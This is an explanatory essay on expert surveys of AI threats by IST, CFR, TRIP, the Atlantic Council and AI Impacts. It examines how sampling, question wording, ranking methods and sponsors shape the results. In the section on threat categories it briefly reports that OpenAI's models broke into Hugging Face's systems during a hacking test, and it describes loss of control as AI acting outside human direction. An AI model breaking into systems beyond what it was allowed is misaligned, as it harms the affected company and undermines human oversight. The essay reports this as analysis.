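# What international relations scholars and national security practitioners say about AI threats: the surveys and how to read them

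## What these surveys ask, and of whom

In surveys of expert opinion on AI threats, people with relevant training or experience judge how dangerous artificial intelligence is and which dangers matter most. Pollsters first surveyed the people who build AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a series that started in 2016. Surveys of foreign policy and security specialists came later, and the two main ones both opened on 30 April 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials and other security specialists. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank with a large membership, gathered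 362 responses.

The two surveys had different purposes. IST asked more than 70 questions about risks and benefits, with separate sections on cyberattack, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. CFR wanted to know what world order might look like in 2035, so it asked mainly who will be able to build frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and whether countries will agree on rules for it. It covered threats indirectly, through policy questions about great-power conflict and how well institutions are coping.

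### Who the respondents are

International relations (IR) scholars are academics who teach or study relations between states. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, surveys them and uses the strictest definition of who counts. Since 2013 its surveys have included Snap Polls, which are short questionnaires on current events. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology*, a scholar must have a post in a political science department, a policy school or a university research institute, and work on something that crosses an international border. War, international law and foreign policy qualify. Human rights and ethnic conflict count only if the scholar studies them in an international context. A specialist in one country who occasionally writes a paper on its relations with a neighbour does not qualify.

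This group's main expertise is in how past crises began, what leaders believed at the time, and which agreements held. Some of them now apply that knowledge to AI. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, which concerns what political leaders and military staff do before any weapon is fired.

TRIP's polls cover current events, and *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the Iran War. IR scholars, as TRIP defines them, are only some of the respondents in the 2026 AI surveys. Of the 232 CFR respondents who described their background, 28 percent (about 65 people) named IR or security studies as their main field, and 17 percent named AI or computer science. The "IR experts" in headlines about AI are usually a broader group than the phrase suggests.

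Security practitioners work, or have worked, on defence, intelligence, diplomacy or weapons policy, in government or close to it. They are the core of IST's sample, in which about 87 percent of respondents serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years and a maximum of 42. The respondents include retired generals, former under secretaries and senior directors from the National Security Council staff. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as the people who write threat assessments and sit on interagency working groups. Their first-hand knowledge is of procedure, such as how warnings reach senior officials, how long the Pentagon takes to buy software, and what a tired duty officer does with an ambiguous signal.

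Not all the respondents are specialists in everything IST asked about. Fifty-five percent listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 15 percent listed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. IST made the specialist parts optional, and 42 people answered the cyber part, 42 the nuclear part and 25 the part on chemical and biological weapons. In that last part, one person's answer can change a result by four percentage points.

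Machine learning (ML) researchers publish technical work on AI and know how a model is trained, how it fails and how fast such failures have been disappearing. For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2023 at six leading outlets, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round, which reached 2,778 researchers.

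Some researchers who publish also work at the leading companies, but those companies now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading figures from academia and the companies, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff.

Other surveys mix the communities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the IST report's four authors also work, runs a standing panel called LEAP. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes AI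 scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong forecasting record. *global foresight 2036*, by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked strategists and professional futurists about the world ten years on, with AI as one subject among many.

| Survey | Group | Fieldwork | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST: Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US security practitioners | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 111 |
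| CFR: Brandt and Segal | CFR members and partner institutes abroad | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | 362 (237 answered all sections) |
| Atlantic Council | Strategists and futurists, citizens of 72 countries | November to December 2025 | 447 |
| MIT and Queensland: *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Mixed AI experts | Late 2025, three rounds | 272 |
| Field and colleagues | ML researchers in labs and universities (interviews) | August to September 2025 | 25 |
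| AI Impacts, 2024 round | ML researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 |
| TRIP, Snap Poll 20 | IR scholars at US universities | 18 to 23 July 2024 | 379 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round: Grace and colleagues | ML researchers | October 2023 | 2,778 |

### The threats they compare

Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. IST's respondents could choose "adversarial misuse", with AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as the examples, or a separate item, "automated disinformation". In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool on Google Earth that let anyone generate fake satellite pictures, and within a day images were circulating that purported to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Those pictures belong under "automated disinformation", so IST's figure for misuse leaves out a good deal that most people would call misuse.

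War between states covers conflicts that AI helps to start and conflicts that AI makes wider or more violent, which specialists call escalation. Several of IST's nuclear respondents described a scenario in which an AI system raises a false alarm or misreads an adversary's move during a crisis. Leaders have minutes to decide and no way to check the output, and an unintended nuclear exchange begins.

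Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published incident reports in the following two weeks. IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July, and all the disclosures that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite are dated 21 July or later, so the respondents gave their views on loss of control before they could have read them.

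The wording on this threat also varies more than on any other. IST asked for the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years, which could mean one runaway program or something much larger. The nearest item in its list of threats to rank was humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, a slow process with no moment of escape. CFR counted loss of control over autonomous military systems among the things that might cause a war between great powers. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Anyone who compares the numbers under one label is comparing answers to four different questions.

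Weak governance means that rules do not exist, conflict with each other, or are not enforced. It is a condition more than an event, and it makes the other three threats harder to prevent. CFR gave its respondents two endpoints, one where all major countries follow common, enforced rules and one where each runs its own competing framework. The disclosures about the summer 2026 incidents are a small example of weak governance. They differed so much in detail and rigour that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what a standard form for disclosures should look like.

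### Ranking, rating and probability

Suppose a pollster asks one official about three dangers over the next ten years. She thinks an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals is 90 percent likely and would kill about 100 people. She thinks a war set off by a false alarm is 2 percent likely and would kill two million, and that loss of control over AI is 1 percent likely and would kill 20 million.

She ranks the cyberattack first because it is the threat she will almost certainly have to deal with. When rating her concern from one to five, she gives the cyberattack and the war a five and loss of control a four. She puts the probability of killing more than ten million people at zero for both the cyberattack and the war, and at 1 percent for loss of control. If she multiplies each threat's chance by the deaths it would cause, she gets 90 expected deaths for the cyberattack, 40,000 for the war and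 200,000 for loss of control, which reverses her ranking. Her answers are consistent, because a threat can rank first even if hardly anyone expects it to end in catastrophe.

A ranking forces respondents to choose, but it doesn't show whether second place was close to first or far behind. A rating lets people mark everything as alarming, and many do. Ranking results also depend on how the pollster adds them up. IST reports some as a top-three share, the percentage of respondents who put an item among their three highest, and others as an average score, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. These two measures can put the same threats in a different order. If four of ten respondents put threat A first and the other six leave it out of their top three, A has a top-three share of 40 percent and an average score of 1.2. If all ten put threat B third, B has a share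 of 100 percent and a score of 1.0.

The MIT and Queensland study shows the effect with real respondents, since the same panel answered all three kinds of question. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that competitive dynamics (the pressure on rivals to cut corners) was among the five risks with the highest severity scores, but not among the five leading risks when the experts named their top three concerns. The loss of a shared sense of reality was among the five leading concerns but not the five most severe risks.

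Probability estimates depend on how each survey defines the harm. IST defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The MIT and Queensland study set its threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major harm as 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. On deaths alone, the highest of these thresholds is 200,000 times the lowest. The invented official's war would meet every threshold except IST's.

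Smaller changes to a question can also affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of AI Impacts' extinction question that added the word "unimpeded" and had people choose a range instead of giving a number. Its authors list both changes among the reasons why their figures differ from those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

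CFR's respondents moved a slider between zero and 100 to show how coherent they expect AI governance to be in 2035. A score of 30 is a position between two extremes, not a 30 percent chance. CFR also reversed the scale for publication. In the questionnaire, zero meant fully coherent, but in the published charts a low score means little coherence.

IST asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that human-level AI would have arrived. A respondent who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050 had a best guess of 2032 but saw a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive by 2050. Such answers are hard to give on a web form. Two respondents entered their years in reverse order and 17 in no consistent order, so IST kept only the middle figure for those 17.

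IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for leadership in AI, a question about values that expertise cannot settle.

### Why poll people who do not build AI

IST's main reason comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who published *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* in 1976. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise him as holding that many conflicts arise less from real clashes of interest or imbalances of power than from how leaders perceive their surroundings, the intentions of others and the effects of their own acts. They illustrate this with an arms build-up. Leaders who see it as aggression can justify a hard response, but if they see it as the act of an insecure neighbour, they will respond quite differently.

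IST applies this to AI. An official who believes that AI wins wars will rely on it for tasks it does badly, and one who dismisses it will fail to use it where it works well. These beliefs are worth recording even when they are wrong, because they affect how officials use AI.

This modest claim seems right. It makes the answers evidence about how officials may behave, but gives no reason to think the answers are correct. In their foreword to the IST report, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, go further and describe the respondents' verdict as largely right. Nothing in Jervis supports that conclusion. His argument also concerns at least two sides who misread each other, and IST polled only Americans. By his reasoning, what Chinese or Russian officers believe about American AI matters just as much, but the survey didn't cover it. The 87 percent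 figure also combines current and former officials, and only those still in office can act on a misperception now.

A second idea of Jervis's shaped the questions. In 1978 he wrote about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten its neighbours into arming. He thought the dilemma was worst when technology favours attack over defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. IST therefore asked its cyber and biological specialists whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge critics of this idea, who doubt that anyone can tell which side a technology favours without knowing the skill and doctrine of the people who use it.

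The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the project behind the survey, also began from the complaint that there was little empirical research on how security officials see advanced AI, and that these officials and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language". The Future of Life Institute, the project's partner and supporter, published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The sponsor's position is relevant to reading the survey, though it does not show that anyone slanted a question.

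The other reason to ask these people is that they may know things about conflict that engineers do not. One of IST's respondents remarked that designing a pathogen matters far less than being able to grow, store and spread it as part of a workable plan of attack. A researcher who measures only what a model can design will miss most of those other steps. But when IST asked what the security community fails to understand about AI, respondents most often said that their colleagues underestimate how fast the technology is moving, and many added that the government has too few people who can check what AI companies tell it.

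## How respondents are recruited, and what that does to the results

IST's respondents say their colleagues underestimate AI, but those colleagues are mostly missing from the sample. About 93 percent of the people who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent analyse AI's risks and opportunities, or plan for them, as part of their job. If the respondents are right about their colleagues, a survey of those colleagues would probably find less alarm.

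How a pollster recruits respondents can affect the results. TRIP writes to every IR scholar it can identify in the United States. CFR wrote to its own members and to partner institutes abroad. IST invited people through its professional contacts.

### Writing to every scholar

TRIP says its coders build the list by hand from department websites, CVs and LinkedIn profiles at the universities in the *U.S. News* rankings and at the military academies. A second round of checks removes people who don't fit the definition. Everyone left on the list gets the questionnaire, so being invited doesn't depend on whom the pollsters know. AI Impacts similarly takes ML researchers' names from conference papers.

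For *TRIP Snap Poll I*, Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues (2014) contacted 2,805 scholars in February 2014 and received 908 responses within 75 hours, a response rate of 32 percent. Because they had a full list of the scholars, they could also compare those who responded with those who did not. Women made up 25 percent of respondents and 27 percent of the list, and full professors made up 36 percent of both. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

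TRIP's response rate has since fallen. In July 2024 TRIP contacted 5,087 scholars and 379 answered, or 7.5 percent. That poll opened four days after the previous one had closed, and some scholars may have been tired of answering. Six other polls between 2023 and 2026 had response rates between 13 and 16 percent. *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest of these, which 949 of 6,088 scholars answered. That is slightly more people than answered in 2014, from a list more than twice as long.

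Respondents also match the list less closely than they used to. In March 2026, women made up 30 percent of respondents but 34 percent of the list, and associate professors were more likely to respond than others. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance. The list itself is also imperfect, since 45 respondents said they were not IR scholars.

Comparisons of this kind cover gender, rank and type of university, but they can't cover opinion. A professor who thinks AI is mostly hype and one who thinks it may start a war can have the same rank at the same university. If only the second answers a poll on AI, TRIP's checks will not detect the resulting bias.

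Even a perfectly representative sample of IR scholars would lean heavily Democratic. In March 2026, 63 percent of those surveyed called themselves Democrats and 3 percent Republicans. TRIP often asks them to set their politics aside, which may be difficult. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *TRIP Snap Poll 19 Report*, split their respondents into four groups and asked each about a large increase in the tariff on Chinese electric cars. Support was 39 percent when the question attributed a plan to quadruple the tariff to Joe Biden, and 22 percent when it attributed the same plan to Donald Trump. Naming a president in a question about AI policy could affect the answers in the same way.

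### Polling an institution's members

CFR emailed its individual and corporate members, along with members of its Council of Councils, an international network of foreign policy institutes. The emails reached people in government, business and research, most of whom would never appear on an academic list. They also reached people who do not work on AI, and 27 percent of respondents rated their own knowledge of AI's technical side at one or two out of five.

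In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 84 percent of respondents were based in North America, though Brandt and Segal write of voices from around the world. Latin America, the Middle East, South and Southeast Asia, and sub-Saharan Africa each supplied less than 1 percent, or at most two people. Brandt and Segal call the respondents foreign policy experts. Forty-three percent work in the private sector, and roughly a quarter of those work for AI labs or infrastructure companies.

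These figures describe only part of the sample. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, put the personal questions last and made them all optional, and 130 of the 362 respondents skipped them. Many had already stopped answering, since 119 people completed only the first two sections. The questions on military conflict and lagging institutions came in the third, so CFR's results on threats rest on about 240 people, while its estimate of who will be able to build frontier AI rests on up to 362.

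Readers can see how the mix of respondents affected a result only for age. Forty-one percent of CFR's respondents who gave an age were 65 or older, compared with 19 percent in TRIP's March 2026 poll. CFR asked whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected two or three, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 or older.

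The overall result was 46 percent for concentration and 54 percent for diffusion. Suppose CFR's respondents had instead had the ages of TRIP's. If we leave out the under-35s and split TRIP's 45-to-54 group evenly between CFR's two younger bands, the weights are 39, 41 and 20 percent:

0.39 × 61 + 0.41 × 53 + 0.20 × 32 ≈ 52 percent

So a different mix of ages would have turned a majority for diffusion into a narrow majority for concentration, without anyone changing their answer. Age may be a proxy for something else, such as how closely people follow AI, but the headline result would change either way.

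Brandt and Segal explain that they wanted the expectations of experts, not a representative sample of the broader population. That is reasonable, but it does not address the harder objection that the CFR members who replied may not think like other foreign policy experts, or even like other CFR members. Brandt and Segal do not say how many people got the email, so readers cannot calculate the response rate.

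### Inviting people through contacts

The best argument for IST's method is that it reached senior officials whom the other two methods would not reliably find. Nobody publishes a list of security practitioners, and many of them would ignore an email from a stranger.

IST sent 350 invitations, some through its professional networks and some to people whom participants had suggested, a technique called snowball sampling. It was aiming for 100 completed questionnaires and got 111. The questionnaire took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished it. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online.

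The $150 payment probably improved the sample. A long questionnaire about AI attracts people who care about AI, and the payment gives busy or indifferent officials some reason to finish it. IST's response rate was 32 percent, the same as TRIP's in 2014 and about twice TRIP's in 2026. CFR's questionnaire took only 10 to 12 minutes, but a third of its respondents still didn't complete it.

But the response rate covers only the 350 people IST chose to invite. People tend to know and recommend others who do similar work, so an official who works on AI policy will mostly suggest others who do too. The respondents' careers suggest that this may have shaped the sample. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, which is far smaller than the other two. These respondents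 come from the policy side of government, which a Washington think tank knows best.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue and who share IST's interests. They also warn that the interviewees may have given more respectable answers than they would have typed in private, though they doubt this affected the totals much. That seems right, because if four of the 16 had changed an answer to please the interviewer, the result would have moved by less than four percentage points.

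The researchers defend the method by saying they wanted people with relevant experience, not estimates for a wider population, and they count it as a strength that 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy. It is a strength for readers who want to know what well-informed officials think. However, the researchers also call their respondents "one of the best barometers" of sentiment in the national security community. A sample chosen for its involvement with AI cannot support that claim, because the community also includes people without that involvement, such as an officer who runs a supply depot and has never attended a meeting on AI.

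### Margins of error, and the people who did not answer

A margin of error measures how far a survey result is likely to be off because of chance in who was picked. If a pollster picks people at random, about 95 of every 100 such samples will give a figure within the margin of the true one. For a result near 50 percent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. With IST's 111 respondents, that is about 9 percentage points. IST would have needed four times as many respondents to halve it.

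Maliniak and colleagues published a margin of error of 2.7 points for their 908 respondents, while the formula gives 3.3. Their margin is smaller because almost a third of all the scholars on the list responded, and a standard correction accounts for the reduced uncertainty. The table omits this correction. Its last column shows what happens when 72 percent of respondents hold some view and nobody knows what the other people contacted think.

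| Sample | Answered | Contacted | Margin if random | Share of those contacted who could hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP, February 2014 | 908 | 2,805 | 3 points | 23 to 91% |
| TRIP, July 2024 | 379 | 5,087 | 5 points | 5 to 98% |
| TRIP, March 2026 | 949 | 6,088 | 3 points | 11 to 96% |
| CFR, all responses | 362 | No figure | 5 points | Unknown |
| CFR, all sections | 237 | No figure | 6 points | Unknown |
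| IST, main survey | 111 | 350 | 9 points | 23 to 91% |
| IST, cyber or nuclear part | 42 | No figure | 15 points | Unknown |
| IST, chemical and biological part | 25 | No figure | 20 points | Unknown |

None of these samples is random, so the margins of error are a best case. Readers can still use them to rule out some conclusions. In IST's smallest panel, a result of 60 percent would be compatible with a true figure of 40 or 80 percent even if IST had chosen the respondents at random.

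The last column deals with non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who don't. Eighty of IST's respondents, or 72 percent, put adversarial misuse among their top three threats. Another 239 people received an invitation but did not complete the survey. The share among all 350 people could be anywhere from 23 percent, if none of those 239 would have chosen misuse, to 91 percent, if all of them would have.

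Neither extreme is likely. If half of the 239 people who did not answer would have chosen misuse, the figure for all 350 is 57 percent, a much smaller majority. The ranking of the threats is more reliable than the percentages. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent, about 23 people behind misuse. To tie with misuse among all 350, disinformation would have to lead by about ten points among those who did not answer, but it trailed by 21 points among those who did.

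By this measure IST did as well as TRIP in 2014 and better than TRIP has done since. But TRIP's range covers nearly every IR scholar in the country, while IST's covers only the 350 people whom IST or its participants thought of. IST's results put no limits on what officials outside those networks might think.

In the foreword to the IST report, Shanahan and Reiner say that IST talked to more than 100 people and chose that number to keep the sample from leaning too far either way. (Most of the 111 respondents filled in a web form.) But a large sample will still lean one way if people on that side are more likely to respond. Suppose half of all security officials are worried about AI, and 40 percent of the worried ones answer surveys about it but only 20 percent of the others do. If IST invited 350 officials, 175 of each kind, it would hear from 70 who are worried and 35 who are not, and would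 report that two-thirds of officials are worried.

Now suppose IST invites 3,500 people. It hears from 700 worried officials and 350 others, and again reports that two-thirds are worried. The margin of error has shrunk from 9 points to 3, so the wrong answer now looks more precise. A different way of choosing people would help, as would some information about those who didn't respond. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their limitations section that the sample probably leans towards people who take AI seriously, and that section is a better guide than the foreword.

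Even a good sample can only show what respondents think, and they can still be wrong. In the February 2014 poll, 57 percent of scholars said that Russia would not intervene militarily in Ukraine and 14 percent said that it would, but Russian forces moved in before the week was over.

### The questionnaires and the sponsors

IST showed every respondent the answer options in the same order, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, especially late in a long questionnaire, and the usual remedy is to shuffle the list for each person. Without shuffling, nobody can separate the effect of an option's position from respondents' real opinion of it, so small gaps between neighbouring items in IST's rankings don't mean much.

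TRIP sometimes tests its own questions by giving different versions to different people, and the effects can be large. *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025) asked about half its respondents whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Five percent said yes, 59 percent said no and the rest did not know. The other half rated the likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100, and their average was 30. Both results can be true, since someone who sees a 30 percent chance of war will reasonably answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. But a news story would give a very different impression depending on which figure it reported.

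IST also collected more than 1,000 written answers. It used language models to find common themes, and team members then read the full text to check and refine the results. The IST report's statements about what "many" or "several" respondents believe come from this process and from questions that respondents could skip. These statements are good evidence that some practitioners make an argument, but weak evidence of how common it is.

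All three projects had outside funding. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, supports TRIP's Snap Polls. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported CFR's project, and CFR told respondents so in the first paragraph of the questionnaire. IST ran its survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. The two organisations launched the project in October 2025, the same month that the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence came out.

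IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions and that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. But a sponsor can still influence a survey through the choice of subject. One declared aim of the IST project was to learn how practitioners think about the probability of losing control of AI, which is the Future of Life Institute's central concern, and the survey includes numbers on it. CFR's questionnaire has no question about the probability of catastrophe or of a general loss of control. IST's respondents may therefore seem more worried about such outcomes than CFR's, who were not asked for a figure.

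Unlike the Atlantic Council's sample, IST's is entirely US-based, and the other two are wholly or mostly North American. In the IST and CFR surveys, almost all the answers about whether AI makes a clash between the United States and China more likely come from the American side.

### Whether TRIP has asked about AI

TRIP is best placed to find out what IR scholars as a discipline think about AI threats, but it does not seem to have asked them. *TRIP Snap Poll 18 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues, 2023) covers a summer 2023 poll on unrest in Russia, migration and gun violence. A year later, TRIP had scholars rate the importance of nine foreign policy issues, including climate change, terrorism and trade, but not AI. *TRIP Snap Poll 21 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) covers the US presidential election. The two polls of 2025 were about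 Trump's first hundred days and the conflict between Iran and Israel, the second of which is described in *TRIP Snap Poll 23 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025). None of these polls has a question on AI, and neither does the first poll, from 2014, or the March 2026 poll on the Iran War.

The views of IR scholars as a discipline on AI as a threat have hardly been measured. Another Snap Poll may include a stray question on the subject, as may the much longer faculty survey that TRIP runs every two or three years. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll 10*, the 2017 edition of that survey went to scholars in more than 30 countries. Political scientists have studied AI, but often as teachers. For example, *Surveying the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Political Science Education*, by Wu and Wu, covers learning and assessment.

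Earlier surveys show how researchers could properly measure the gap between academics and policymakers. The *Ivory Tower Survey 2012* (2012) compared the two groups' views on the top foreign policy problems facing the United States, including cybersecurity. Thirty-two percent of the academics and 42 percent of the policymakers named the rise of China. Because both groups were judging the same problem, the ten-point gap is fairly easy to interpret. The IST and CFR surveys don't provide comparable figures for the two groups on AI.

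In 2017, Pew Research Center compared scholars' answers to TRIP's questions with those of the public in the United States and 37 other countries. The scholars were more worried about climate change and less worried about refugees and the Islamic State group. If TRIP asked about AI in the same way, readers could tell whether scholars are more alarmed about it than the public.

Such a poll would also need careful reading. Arnett (2019) notes that a majority of scholars in TRIP's December 2017 poll named climate change among the three most important foreign policy issues, although fewer than 3 percent of the IR publications TRIP had catalogued were specifically about the environment. Many of these scholars must have answered as well-read citizens rather than as people who had studied the subject. Scholars asked about AI would probably do the same.

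For now, the closest we have to a survey of the discipline is the answers of about 65 CFR respondents who gave IR or security studies as their main field, some of whom may not be academics. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 12 points. Brandt and Segal's published account breaks down the answers by age but not by field.

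## How AI ranks among other threats

IST's questionnaire and CFR's questionnaire on AI and world order covered only AI. An official who ranked misuse first among IST's AI threats might still worry far more about a war over Taiwan, and IST's results would not show it. Broader surveys allow that comparison, and three come out every winter. The Atlantic Council asks strategists about the next ten years. CFR, in a survey separate from its AI project, asks foreign policy specialists which conflicts to expect in the coming year. The World Economic Forum asks people in business, government, universities and charities about global risks.

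AI's rank depends heavily on the question asked. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the same respondents ranked AI eighth of 33 risks for 2026, thirtieth over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

All three organisations collected their latest answers between August and December 2025, before the 2026 Iran War and the AI incidents of summer 2026. Either could have changed how the threats ranked.

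### The Atlantic Council's strategists

The Atlantic Council draws respondents for its Global Foresight survey from its own network, so the sample is a convenience sample, like IST's. In late 2025, about half the respondents were US citizens, one was a Chinese citizen and none were Russian citizens. About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. Few are likely to be IR scholars. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 percent of its respondents worked in academic or educational institutions, or about 46 people across all subjects.

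The last three rounds all included a question on whether AI will, on balance, have a positive or negative effect on global affairs over the next ten years. The published reports describe the question in the same terms each time and compare the answers across years. The table also gives the share of respondents who expect the world to be worse off in a decade.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | US citizens | AI positive | AI negative | World worse off |
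|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 288 | 60% | 51% | 38% | 60% |
| November to December 2024 | 357 | 55% | 58% | 29% | 62% |
| November to December 2025 | 447 | 52% | 56% | 32% | 63% |

The 29 percent for 2024 comes from subtracting the three-point rise reported in *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) from its negative share of 32 percent. Aylward and colleagues take the rise as a sign that expectations of harm are increasing. It is too small to support that, because chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between two random samples of this size. Over the full two years the negative share fell by six points, which could also be chance.

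The drop from 38 to 29 percent between 2023 and 2024 is harder to put down to luck. But the Atlantic Council doesn't track a fixed panel, and a change in who answers can look like a change of mind. Age matters a good deal here. In 2023, 56 percent of respondents over 50 expected AI to do good and 33 percent expected harm, while among those under 50 the figures were 39 and 52 percent. About 66 percent of that year's respondents were over 50, compared with about 75 percent in 2025. Suppose nobody's opinion had changed within either age group. The share expecting a positive effect would then have been:

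2023: 0.66 × 56 + 0.34 × 39 ≈ 50 percent

2025: 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 39 ≈ 52 percent

The older sample could account for one or two points of the five-point rise between those years. Aylward and colleagues suggest that younger people may see the dangers of new technology more clearly or may fear for their own jobs, but acknowledge that they cannot confirm either explanation with their data. Women were also less hopeful than men in 2023. Among women, 44 percent were positive and 44 percent negative, compared with 53 percent and 36 percent among men.

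The safest reading of the series is that a modest majority of this network has expected AI to do more good than harm since 2023, with no clear trend. Many respondents were pessimistic about the world in general. In 2025, 63 percent expected a worse world and 56 percent expected AI to help, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent held both views. Many were also pessimistic about social media. In 2023, 81 percent expected it to have a negative effect on global affairs, more than twice the share who expected this of AI.

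But the phrase "on balance" lets respondents offset harms against benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to help terrorists can answer "positive" and still worry about the terrorists. The figures therefore don't measure how serious respondents think AI's dangers are.

### AI against war and climate change

The Atlantic Council comes closest to ranking AI against other threats when it asks respondents to name the single biggest threat to global prosperity over the next ten years. In 2023, 37 percent chose climate change and 25 percent chose war between major powers. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2024, 28 percent (about 100 people) chose war, while 6 percent (about 21 people) chose job losses and economic disruption from advances in technology such as AI.

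A year later the technology option had risen to 14 percent, or about 63 people. Chance would explain a rise of about four points at most, so this is the only clear change on AI in the Atlantic Council's results. But the option is about jobs. A respondent who fears an AI system might misread a radar screen and start a war would presumably tick "war", and one who fears an engineered disease has no reason to tick an option about employment. The 14 percent therefore measures how many people put economic disruption first, and leaves out anyone who mainly fears violence from AI.

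The latest round also asked which events respondents expect by 2036. Fifty-eight percent expect AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability at any task. More expect China to try to take Taiwan by force (70 percent) or at least one more country to acquire nuclear weapons (85 percent), and fewer expect another world war (just over 40 percent). Most respondents still expect AI's overall effect to be good. It is unclear whether they considered how human-level AI would affect the other events on the list. The Atlantic Council's own senior director for technology programmes, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, commented at the time that more data and computing power would not necessarily produce AI at that level.

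Respondents also see other problems as more likely to bring countries together. When asked in 2023 where global cooperation would expand most over the decade, 49 percent chose climate change and about 14 percent chose the governance of technology. Twenty-four percent of respondents under 50 chose technology governance, compared with 9 percent of older respondents.

### AI in CFR's list of possible conflicts

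For its annual survey of conflicts, CFR's Center for Preventive Action used social media to ask for suggestions in October 2025. CFR's regional specialists helped cut these to thirty "contingencies", meaning specific events that could plausibly happen in 2026 and harm US interests. In November the center sent the list to about 15,000 US officials, foreign policy experts and academics. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares 2025) reports about 620 replies, a response rate of 4 percent, which is about half the lowest rate among TRIP's recent polls.

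Respondents rated each event's likelihood and its impact on US interests as high, moderate or low, and CFR sorted the thirty events into three tiers of priority. The only event that mentions AI is a highly disruptive, AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure by a state or another group. It was in the top tier, with moderate likelihood and high impact.

CFR defines moderate likelihood as an even chance that the event happens during the year. It defines high impact as a direct threat to the US homeland, a treaty ally or a vital interest, which would therefore probably lead to an American military response. Four other events received the same ratings: a severe crisis over Taiwan, armed clashes between Russia and NATO members, renewed fighting between Iran and Israel, and a confrontation set off by North Korean nuclear tests. Respondents rated five more events as equally damaging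 and more likely, including a worsening war in Ukraine, US strikes in Venezuela and growing political violence in the United States.

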